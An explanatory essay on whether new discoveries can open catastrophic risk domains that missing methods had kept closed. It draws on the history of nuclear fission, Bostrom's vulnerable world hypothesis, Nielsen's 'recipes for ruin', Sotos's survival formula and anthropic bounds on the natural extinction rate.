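# Whether new technical knowledge can open risks that missing methods had kept closed

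## How a missing method can keep a risk closed

A global catastrophe is an event that would kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilization across most of the world. Some catastrophes, such as a large asteroid impact, have been possible for as long as people have existed. Others became possible only once somebody had learned how to cause them. Nobody in 1900, for example, could have started a nuclear war, even if they had wanted to. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and natural scientists disagree about whether research will make further catastrophes possible, and about how reassuring it is that none has happened so far.

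Nuclear weapons are the natural first example because historians can trace their development in detail from speculation to the first test.

### From "moonshine" to the first test

Physicists knew about the energy inside atoms decades before anyone could release it. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists received the discovery, collects some forty years of similar remarks. Few of the speakers doubted how much energy atoms held, but they disagreed about whether it could be released.

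On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". Reports of his wording differ in a way that affects whether he was wrong. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he spoke only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the version from a 1939 biography, which the UC San Diego Library keeps with the physicist Leo Szilard's recollections, he added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

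The narrower claim was true. The means available to him were machines that fired protons at light elements, and by his own later figures only about one proton in a hundred million split a lithium nucleus, releasing about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles). At that rate, accelerating protons through a million volts would take about six million times as much energy as they released. But the broader claim was a forecast about methods nobody had thought of yet, and the inefficiency of proton beams could not support it.

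Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in the newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a London street when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron, split, and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction if someone assembled enough of it. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this realization to 12 September. Starting from a single neutron, eighty doublings produce about 10<sup>24</sup> neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

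Szilard had the outline of a bomb but no element that could sustain the chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to test all 92 elements one by one, but he couldn't raise the 2,000 pounds he thought it would cost. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By the last days of 1938 he had given up on indium as well, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

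That same December, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and that each split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts from the most energetic chemical reactions. Szilard cabled London to ignore his letter. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that such a split was impossible, but he changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the pulses on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

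Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in the mid-1930s and mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Laboratories split uranium atoms for several years without noticing, because they lacked the idea that a nucleus could break into large pieces. Badash and colleagues observe that every optimist before 1938 had counted on improving some known process, and that no one had anticipated a new phenomenon.

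Knowing about fission was not enough to build a weapon. By April 1939 experimenters in Paris and New York had found that each fission released between two and three and a half neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible. But Niels Bohr had argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest. Separating enough of it seemed preposterous to him, and he told colleagues at Princeton that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

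Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a formula that year for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because nobody had yet measured the relevant quantities precisely. A few months later he and Frisch put in rough values. Frisch and Peierls (1940) began *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* by noting that earlier arguments "seemed to exclude this possibility". They estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams of pure uranium-235, while the modern figure is about 46 kilograms.

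The estimate was too low by a factor of nearly eighty, but this did little harm to the conclusion, because others had been thinking in tons and the correct figure, 46 kilograms, is also far less than a ton. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) similarly concludes that the estimate was far too low but the analysis was fundamentally sound. The memorandum rescued the British project and revived a faltering American one.

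Bohr was nearly right about the effort. The United States spent two billion dollars, much of it on plants to separate uranium-235 and on reactors to make plutonium, a second usable material that nobody had identified in 1939. Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. According to the U.S. Army, even at the end of 1944 no one could guarantee that the bomb would work.

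Digital History's *Decision Making* records what Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to President Harry Truman, told him about the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces the report in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called it the first nuclear explosion in history.

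*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that it is a mistake to laugh at Leahy. He had taught physics and chemistry at the Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. In a memoir excerpted in Kennesaw State University's *Testimony of Akira Onogi*, he wrote that his long experience with explosives had misled him. That seems right, because his expertise came entirely from chemical explosives, which release tens of millions of times less energy per reaction than fission does. Papers Past's *A-Bombing of Japan Was Needless* reports that by the time he published the memoir, he had reversed his view and was calling a future atomic attack on the United States a practical certainty.

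### Four barriers

Several different obstacles stood between the physicists of 1933 and the bomb, and they fell at different times and for different reasons.

1. An unknown principle. Until December 1938 nobody knew that uranium nuclei split. Szilard had the chain reaction in the abstract, but without fission he could not connect it to any real substance.
2. A known principle with no workable method. From early 1939 any physicist could read about fission, and newspapers speculated about craters the size of New York. A method is a procedure that someone can actually carry out, and for six more years there was none.
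3. A method that few people hold. After July 1945 the procedure existed, and a small number of people in one alliance controlled it.
4. Physical conditions that do not arise unaided. Uranium ore does not blow up in the ground. Its uranium-235 lies scattered among 140 times as much of the common form, and a bomb needs the rare form in concentrated bulk.

The fourth barrier misled some very good physicists. Rutherford assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were dangerous, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch reasoned in a similar way in 1939, when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him: uranium deposits still existed, so fission must yield too few neutrons. About a year later he was calculating the critical mass. The ore had never been a test of the bomb, because no deposit reproduced what a separation plant could produce. (The physicists who made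 the wartime calculation on igniting the atmosphere had to ask a related question about nature's own trials.)

Discovery removes the first of these obstacles completely and quickly, as Oppenheimer's afternoon suggests, and is hard to undo. In 1939 Szilard persuaded several groups to hold back their papers on neutrons, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. Two days after the team's paper of 22 April, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a nuclear explosive.

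Removing the second barrier requires knowledge, but in the nuclear case knowledge was far from sufficient. The Americans also needed ore, factories, money and skilled people, some of whose skill was tacit knowledge that written instructions can't convey. The third barrier falls when a method spreads through publication, theft or independent work, and a simpler method would spread faster. Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment* reports that Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, warned before the first test that the Anglo-American monopoly would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, close to when Bush had predicted.

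The fourth barrier is the hardest to generalize about. Knowing how stars explode gives nobody the means to set one off, so some physical conditions will stay out of reach however much people learn. Nielsen imagines a planet at the other extreme, where the air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium under a thin crust of oxide. Nothing there ever burns. Yet an inhabitant with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, and the oxygen this released would keep the fire burning as it spread across the sand. The main barrier on that planet is ignorance of chemistry. Uranium falls somewhere between these extremes. Physicists learned which conditions they needed, and then industry had to create them at enormous cost.

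A risk can also have several barriers that must be removed in turn, so a major discovery may remove one without yet making a catastrophe possible. By January 1939, the discovery of nuclear fission had removed the first barrier to nuclear war, but such a war was still impossible because other barriers remained.

### Risk domains and missing statistics

A *risk domain* is a class of catastrophes that share a cause, such as nuclear war or pandemics of engineered pathogens. A domain is *closed* while a missing method or physical condition makes every catastrophe in it impossible, and *open* once nothing required is missing. Nuclear war was closed in 1938 and open by the autumn of 1945, at least if the destruction of cities counts as a catastrophe. If only the collapse of civilization counts, it opened later, when arsenals had grown. A domain is open even if few people have the method, since those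 few can use it, as the United States did twice in August 1945 when no other country had the bomb.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, about ten of every thousand worlds intact at the start of a year would suffer a catastrophe by its end. *Exposure* is the time, or the number of trials, during which a catastrophe of a given kind could have happened. Humanity's exposure to nuclear war is about eighty years, although the species is hundreds of thousands of years old. Exposure to laboratory accidents is often better measured in experiments than in years.

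Suppose the hazard rate *h* is the same every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without catastrophe is then (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a rate of 1 percent, the chance of getting through fifty years is about 60 percent. In a closed domain *h* is zero, so the chance is 100 percent for any number of years.

A closed domain produces no accidents, and therefore no accident statistics. Suppose two people in 1938 disagree about how dangerous nuclear weapons would be if anyone built them. One expects a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, and the other expects 5 percent. Both would predict no nuclear war in any year up to then, so the historical record cannot favor either estimate. Counting those years as evidence of safety would be a mistake, because no one was exposed to the risk.

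To the people inside it, a closed domain looks just like an open one with a very low hazard rate, because nothing happens in either. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet could point to a record without fires, but they would not be able to tell from that record alone whether fire was impossible, rare, or impossible only until they learned a little more chemistry.

### Three questions and four positions

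One well-documented case proves that new technical knowledge can open closed domains, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Many estimates of catastrophic risk use a constant-risk model, in which the hazard rate is the same in every period. It is doubtful whether this kind of reasoning can allow for a *discovery effect*, a change in the hazard rate caused by new knowledge. It is also unclear how much we can infer about current risk from failed attempts to cause mass death or from expert warnings that did not come true.

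Writers on these questions take roughly four positions, and a person can consistently hold more than one of them. The first is that discovery opens new risks. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The second is that survival so far is reassuring, because a high hazard rate would probably be evident by now. The third is that practical barriers outlast discovery, so people who know a principle, or even have written instructions, may still be unable to put them into practice. The fourth is that knowledge removes more risk than it adds, because the same research that creates some dangers also protects against others, including natural ones.

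## The case that discovery opens new risks

### Lions and lambs

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann gave an early and very general version of the view that discovery opens new risks. He had contributed to the bomb project at Los Alamos and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that technological progress now had to take place in surroundings that were "undersized and underorganized". Earlier generations had coped with faster progress by spreading their activities over more territory, but techniques that affect the whole earth leave no more territory to spread into.

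Von Neumann's examples were mostly nuclear weapons and climate control, but he meant the argument to apply to technology in general. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the central passage, where von Neumann says the danger comes from techniques that are themselves useful, or closely related to useful ones, rather than from any one perverse invention. In his words, "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." Fission, for example, drives both power stations and bombs, so the physicists who counted its neutrons in 1939 were learning about both.

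If von Neumann was right, governments can't keep a domain closed just by banning harmful research, because the research that opens it will usually look worth funding. He still expected safety to come from a long run of small, correct decisions, and he thought humans had so far shown an ability to come through such tests.

His argument does not establish how large the danger is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judges that the dangers people now create exceed the natural ones. Humans have survived about two thousand centuries of asteroids, eruptions and natural epidemics, so the chance that such hazards will end the species in any one century must be small. But human power has grown until people can threaten humanity themselves, which Ord dates to the first nuclear weapons. The long survival record gives little reassurance about these newer dangers, because nearly all of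 it predates them.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial, while grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and he credits luck rather than wise policy.

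Stated loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire a set of capabilities that makes civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The threshold is still well below extinction, so although Bostrom considers technological dangers plausibly greater than natural ones, he finds the case less clear for devastation than for outcomes that would permanently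 ruin humanity's future.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when countries see vital security interests at stake.
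- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that discovery opens closed domains. Nuclear war became possible in 1945, yet he counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball, because they are so hard to make that only nine states have them. Someone could therefore accept that research keeps opening new domains but reject his hypothesis because they think none of those domains will make devastation extremely likely.

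The exact form of the hypothesis also differs from the loose one in requiring a dangerous technology that people will actually find. A black ball could stay in the urn forever. Bostrom assumes that continued research would eventually reach it, but Nielsen remarks that most possible technologies will probably never be discovered, because there are far too many combinations of matter and information to search.

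Easy destruction is only one of the routes to catastrophe that Bostrom describes. A discovery could also give powerful states an advantage in attacking first. Missile submarines, for example, help deter a nuclear strike because an attacker can't be sure of finding them, so an invention that made them easy to track would weaken that deterrent. In another scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and billions of people ruin it through ordinary activities that each do very little damage. He also considers experiments that go disastrously wrong even though everyone involved meant well.

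### Easy nukes

In his best-known thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that Szilard, thinking about Rutherford's speech in 1933, had discovered a nuclear explosive that anyone could make by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. Suppose he wins over President Roosevelt, as he and Einstein did in reality, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, some would work it out, and a few of them would tell colleagues or publish. Even if nobody in the United States talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

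Once the method was public, governments could only try to remove the materials. Metal is too common to remove. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would remain scattered everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities might shoot anyone they caught with forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, but the method remains available to whoever rebuilds.

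The real bomb required years of work, uranium plants and a skilled workforce. In the thought experiment, a bomb needs none of these, so learning the principle is nearly the same as having the weapon.

Nielsen points out that energy was never the obstacle to cheap nuclear bombs. An explosion of one kiloton releases about four trillion joules, and the same amount of electricity would cost around $50,000 wholesale. He estimates that a large modern American warhead costs even less per kiloton, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars, including development. Most of the expense of the first bombs came from obtaining the material, and a physicist could not have deduced the scarcity of uranium-235 from the energy involved. Szilard therefore had no way of ruling out a cheap route to a bomb in 1933, though none of this suggests that one exists.

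A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people can make a weapon with a year of work. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, though terrorism would become much more dangerous. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

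Easy nukes fall between these cases because one bomb could not ruin civilization, but hundreds of people acting separately could. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. The figure is a guess, but the conclusion would change only if it were far too high.

### Recipes for ruin

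Nielsen's idea of a "recipe for ruin" is narrower than Bostrom's idea of a black ball. A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Black balls also include technologies that only great powers can use, and even ideologies and institutional designs.

His planet of magnesium sand shows how such a recipe could go unnoticed. Its inhabitants would think a planet-wide fire absurd until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and by then they would also know how to start one.

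The example proves that a danger can be real, easy to trigger and wholly unsuspected. The inhabitants would have been wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that nobody had ever seen anything like it, so this common reason for dismissing such dangers is unsound.

But the example is not evidence that a similar recipe exists on Earth. Nielsen chose the sand and the air to make the fire possible, and an author could just as easily describe a planet whose chemists never find anything dangerous. Nielsen also admits that he made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, without detailed calculations. Even if such calculations showed that the fire was impossible, the general point would probably still hold, because fission was a real case of a large and unsuspected source of destructive power, though it was much harder to use than Nielsen's recipe.

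Nielsen believes that, under present institutions, people will probably find a recipe for ruin, though he doesn't offer a full argument for this. In his 2024 essay he suggests that people's views depend heavily on their training, since physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists have not. That may well explain why people disagree, but it gives an outsider little help in deciding who is right, because physicists may remember the surprises better than the many searches that found nothing.

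### Counting the people who hold a method

"Easy nukes" is a story about what happens once very many people can do enormous harm. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos turns a similar story into a formula. He is interested in why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, so he counts a civilization as ended when it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances.

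Let *E* be the number of people, groups or states that hold a means of ending civilization, and let *P* be the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. A single holder gets through a year without using it with probability 1 − *P*. If the holders act independently, all of them get through the year with probability (1 − *P*)<sup>*E*</sup>. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is then

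*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

Sotos considers a case in which a million people hold the technology, roughly the number hospitals might someday employ to engineer viruses for treating patients. He assumes that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to end civilization, which makes the total risk about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, civilization has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting 700 years, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of lasting 7,000.

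He estimates that *E* is now about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two holders, the median reaches 1,000 years if each has no more than a 0.035 percent chance of acting per year. With a million holders, each would have to be half a million times less likely to act to reach the same median, a standard that no screening program for hospital staff could plausibly verify.

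In a closed domain, *E* is zero, and so is the hazard rate. After the method has spread, *E* is large and the hazard rate is roughly *EP*. The discovery effect is the jump between these two rates. Sotos's basic formula is a constant-risk model because it holds *E* and *P* fixed. It describes the period after the jump but doesn't predict when the jump will come or how large it will be. When he instead lets *E* grow by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years shortens to about 190.

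The results depend on assumptions that are easy to dispute. To estimate how many people might acquire a biological method, Sotos searched a database of medical research for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. But he defines a holder as someone who can both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and writing five papers on genetics is very weak evidence of that ability. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. No comparable data exist for *P*, so he chooses its value himself.

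He also assumes that the first use always succeeds and always ends civilization. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalize, drops that assumption. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and he found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. But these inputs imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. Bostrom's threshold for devastation would be crossed almost immediately, and only a small remnant of humanity would be alive for most of the 8,000 years.

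Sotos describes his survival times as a best case for any given average value of *P*. This is correct if the holders differ from one another, since one person who is certain to act is enough to cause a catastrophe however harmless the others are, but it is wrong if the uncertainty is about a value they all share. Suppose that *P* is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion, for an average of one in a billion. With a million holders, the chance of surviving 700 years is then about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent when *P* is known to be one in a billion. Someone who is very unsure how dangerous people are should therefore expect somewhat longer survival than his formula gives.

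Sotos and Bostrom also differ on how much having fewer dangerous people would help. In Sotos's formula, halving the number of holders doubles the median survival time. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from cheap weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilization, so halving their number will rarely change the outcome. The two results can both be right, because Sotos measures how long disaster takes to arrive and Bostrom estimates whether it arrives at all.

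The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize many of the people in it, although his main illustration is a character in a science fiction novel. If he is right, politics can raise or lower *P*, so a formula that holds it constant for centuries is unrealistic.

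### Is there a black ball?

Bostrom calls the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis an open question. He claims only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, so the objection that he has not proved the world vulnerable does not address his claim. Even this modest claim needs support, and the urn metaphor provides none because it only describes the hypothesis. Someone who believes that every ball in the urn is white or grey would have expected exactly the history that has occurred.

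Bostrom's remark that humanity has "just been lucky" has the same weakness. If the urn holds no black ball, it took no luck to avoid drawing one. Ćirković complains that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science. Bostrom is right about nuclear weapons in one sense, because nobody in 1933 knew how hard they would be to make, and for all anyone knew they could have been much easier. But this is luck relative to people's ignorance, and we can't infer from it how many dangerous inventions remain. A formula such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened, helps only if future draws are sufficiently like past ones.

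Nielsen suggests comparing the vulnerable world hypothesis with a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that even without stronger policing or global governance, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that would almost inevitably end civilization. He sees a range of positions between the two and objects to treating the friendly hypothesis as a default that needs no argument. His objection seems fair, since neither hypothesis follows from civilization's survival so far.

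A more serious defect of the urn is that its balls have fixed colors. Nielsen observes that a pathogen could devastate one population and barely affect another that already had immunity. Long-range missiles would likewise have mattered less if someone had built an effective shield before several countries had them. Whether an invention is a black ball can therefore depend on what people invented earlier, and protective inventions may make a later one harmless. Bostrom recognizes some of this, and suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their color and tying some together with string so that drawing one pulls out others.

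These repairs weaken the metaphor more than the hypothesis, which is worded in terms of a set of capabilities rather than single balls. But a believer now has to account for the defenses that exist when a destructive technique arrives, as well as the technique itself. Nielsen allows that some recipes might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against in any environment. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface would qualify, but he considers that merely conceivable. He takes self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings more seriously.

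Ćirković objects to treating discoveries as random draws. Inventors build on existing technologies in steps that they can explain, so he proposes mapping the whole tree of possible technologies and finding the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He argues that this doesn't require knowing every detail, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without memorizing every part. Such a map could help with dangers that are a step or two beyond current practice, but it would probably have missed fission, which even the optimists about atomic energy had not anticipated. Ćirković answers doubts about his map by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, but their mistakes are also a reason to doubt that experts could draw it.

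Many people in technology say that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poisons, germs or computer hacking. The economist Robin Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. It is reasonable to ask for data from people who say that mass destruction gets easier every year, because they are claiming a trend. The lack of data is a weaker objection to the fear of a sudden discovery, which past trends may not predict. A 1938 chart of the power of explosives would have shown decades of progress in chemistry, but nothing in it would have pointed to uranium.

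## What survival so far shows, and what constant-risk models leave out

Human survival is a very long and undisputed record, so Hanson's complaint about missing data does not apply to it. Ord took the record as good evidence that natural hazards pose little risk, but found little reassurance in it about the dangers people have created since 1945. How well the record supports each conclusion depends on what levels of risk it can rule out.

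### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. Survival time reflects all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has noticed and that a sum of the known risks would leave out.

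Let *μ* be the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, and suppose that it stays constant. If *T* is the total lifespan of the species, the chance that it lasts at least *t* years is

*P*(*T* ≥ *t*) = *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>

For small rates this is practically the same as the formula (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup> for getting through *n* years without catastrophe.

Statisticians call the expression a likelihood when they hold the observation fixed and vary the rate. Here the observation is 200,000 years of survival. If *μ* were one in a hundred million, surviving that long would have been almost certain. If *μ* were 1 in 1,000, it would have been practically impossible. To find the rate at which survival would have had a one-in-a-million chance, set the expression equal to one in a million and solve for *μ*:

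*μ* = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

That is about 1 in 14,000 a year, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the true rate almost guaranteed to be lower. To find the rate at which survival would have had a one-in-ten chance, we replace the numerator of 13.8 with 2.3, which gives about 1 in 87,000 a year. They think the true rate is likely to be below this too.

These statements describe how well different rates fit the record, so they are not yet probabilities for the rates. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a rate of 1 in 50,000 could reasonably keep that view, since the record counts against it by a factor of only about fifty, whereas a factor of a million would outweigh almost any earlier opinion.

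By the same reasoning, a longer record of survival lowers the upper limit on risk. Fossils from Morocco suggest that modern humans are about 315,000 years old, which lowers the likely limit to 1 in 137,000 a year. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and counting all of that time lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000.

The bounds also fit what is known about other species and particular hazards. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year for a single species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometers across strike the earth about once every six million years.

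By one recent estimate, volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material happen every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the looser bound would allow extinctions. But most eruptions of this size probably come nowhere near killing everyone. The worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

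### Survivors studying their own past

Humans could never find evidence that their species went extinct 50,000 years ago, because only survivors can examine the record. Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, even if most species like it did not. A bias that arises in this way is called an *observation selection effect*.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the earth's long survival cannot show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, since observers necessarily live in places that have escaped them. They relied instead on the earth's relatively late formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had become widespread. From this they derived an upper limit of one such event per billion years.

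Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same problem undermines their bound. They supposed that a new human species has to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can study the past, and asked how the bound would change under four models of when that step occurs.

In the simplest model, a species develops science by chance, with the same probability every year. Even if this normally takes far longer than 200,000 years, the looser bound moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the tighter one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The shift is small because, when the extinction rate is high, only species that develop science early survive long enough to do so. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. The few species that develop science will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their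 histories will be short. A long history therefore remains evidence against a high extinction rate.

Another model lets the chance of the step rise over time, and a further one requires several steps in sequence. If two steps are required, a typical observer in the same example would look back on about 2,000 years, so the bound still holds.

It fails in the model where the step takes a fixed time. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that has just developed it has survived for 200,000 years, whatever the extinction rate. The likelihood becomes *e*<sup>−*μ*(*t*−*τ*)</sup>, where *τ* is the fixed time. When *τ* equals *t*, the likelihood is 1 for every value of *μ*, so survival is no longer evidence for one rate over another. Models with a rising chance or many steps come close to this result when they make early science almost impossible. With 16 steps, for example,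 200,000 years of survival could be typical even at the looser bound, but the chance of developing science within 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence in late development unrealistic. They point out that art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while traces in Africa are as old as 164,000 years. Art is very different from science, but a gap of more than 100,000 years is hard to reconcile with a strict timetable for development.

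Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bound holds even if the timetable was strict. Suppose science really does take 200,000 years. Humans could have gone extinct before developing it, so the fact that they didn't is evidence that extinction is rare. The adjusted calculation leaves out this evidence because it assumes from the start that humans survived long enough to reach this stage.

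Thomas recovers the original bound by calculating the chance that humans would both survive and develop science by now. This equals *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup> multiplied by the chance that a surviving species would have developed science in that time. The second chance does not depend on *μ*, so it cancels when we compare one extinction rate with another.

He also replies to *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. In one of its examples, each period has a 50 percent chance of an enormous eruption, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. A period then has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in only about one period in eleven, when the true rate is 5.5 times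 higher.

The arithmetic is right for someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is one half. The survivors don't know this, so they have to compare how probable their history would be under different chances. If the chance of an eruption were one in two in every period, people would survive twenty periods only about six times in a million. If it were one in eleven, they would survive about 18 percent of the time. A long history with few eruptions is therefore evidence that the chance is low, which is what people would conclude if they ignored selection effects.

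To test this conclusion, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on earth. She learns that humans have survived for a very long time and reasonably infers that their extinction rate is low. A human with the same information differs only in knowing that he is the human and not the Martian, which seems irrelevant to the rate. Thomas expects disagreement about a related step, on how people should reason if they do not know who they are. But his answer to the original question, what the total evidence supports, is convincing. For natural extinction the dispute also matters little in practice, because the bound holds in most of the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried.

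### A limit on the average

If the extinction rate varied, the same calculation still limits its average over the whole period, because the chance of surviving to the present depends on the total accumulated hazard. But we usually want to know the current rate, and the average is a good guide to that only if the rate has stayed the same or fallen.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bounds apply only to risks that "have either remained constant or declined over human history", which leaves out nuclear weapons and man-made climate change.

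Suppose that people have faced a 1 percent chance of extinction every year since 1945. The hazard over those 81 years adds up to 0.81, which raises the average over 200,000 years by only about 4 in a million a year. That is less than the tighter of the two bounds, about 11.5 in a million. Humans would have had roughly a 44 percent chance of surviving from 1945 to now, so their survival would not be surprising. But if the same rate continued, they would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years.

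The rate since 1945 would have to be about 2.8 percent a year for the average to reach the tighter bound, and about 17 percent for it to reach the looser one. We would get the same two figures from the 81 years since 1945 alone, because nobody could have fought a nuclear war in the earlier 199,919 years.

Survival since 1945 still makes it very hard to believe that nuclear weapons were ever likely to kill everyone within five years. But it is compatible with annual risks from practically zero to a few percent, and most disagreement about nuclear risk falls within that range.

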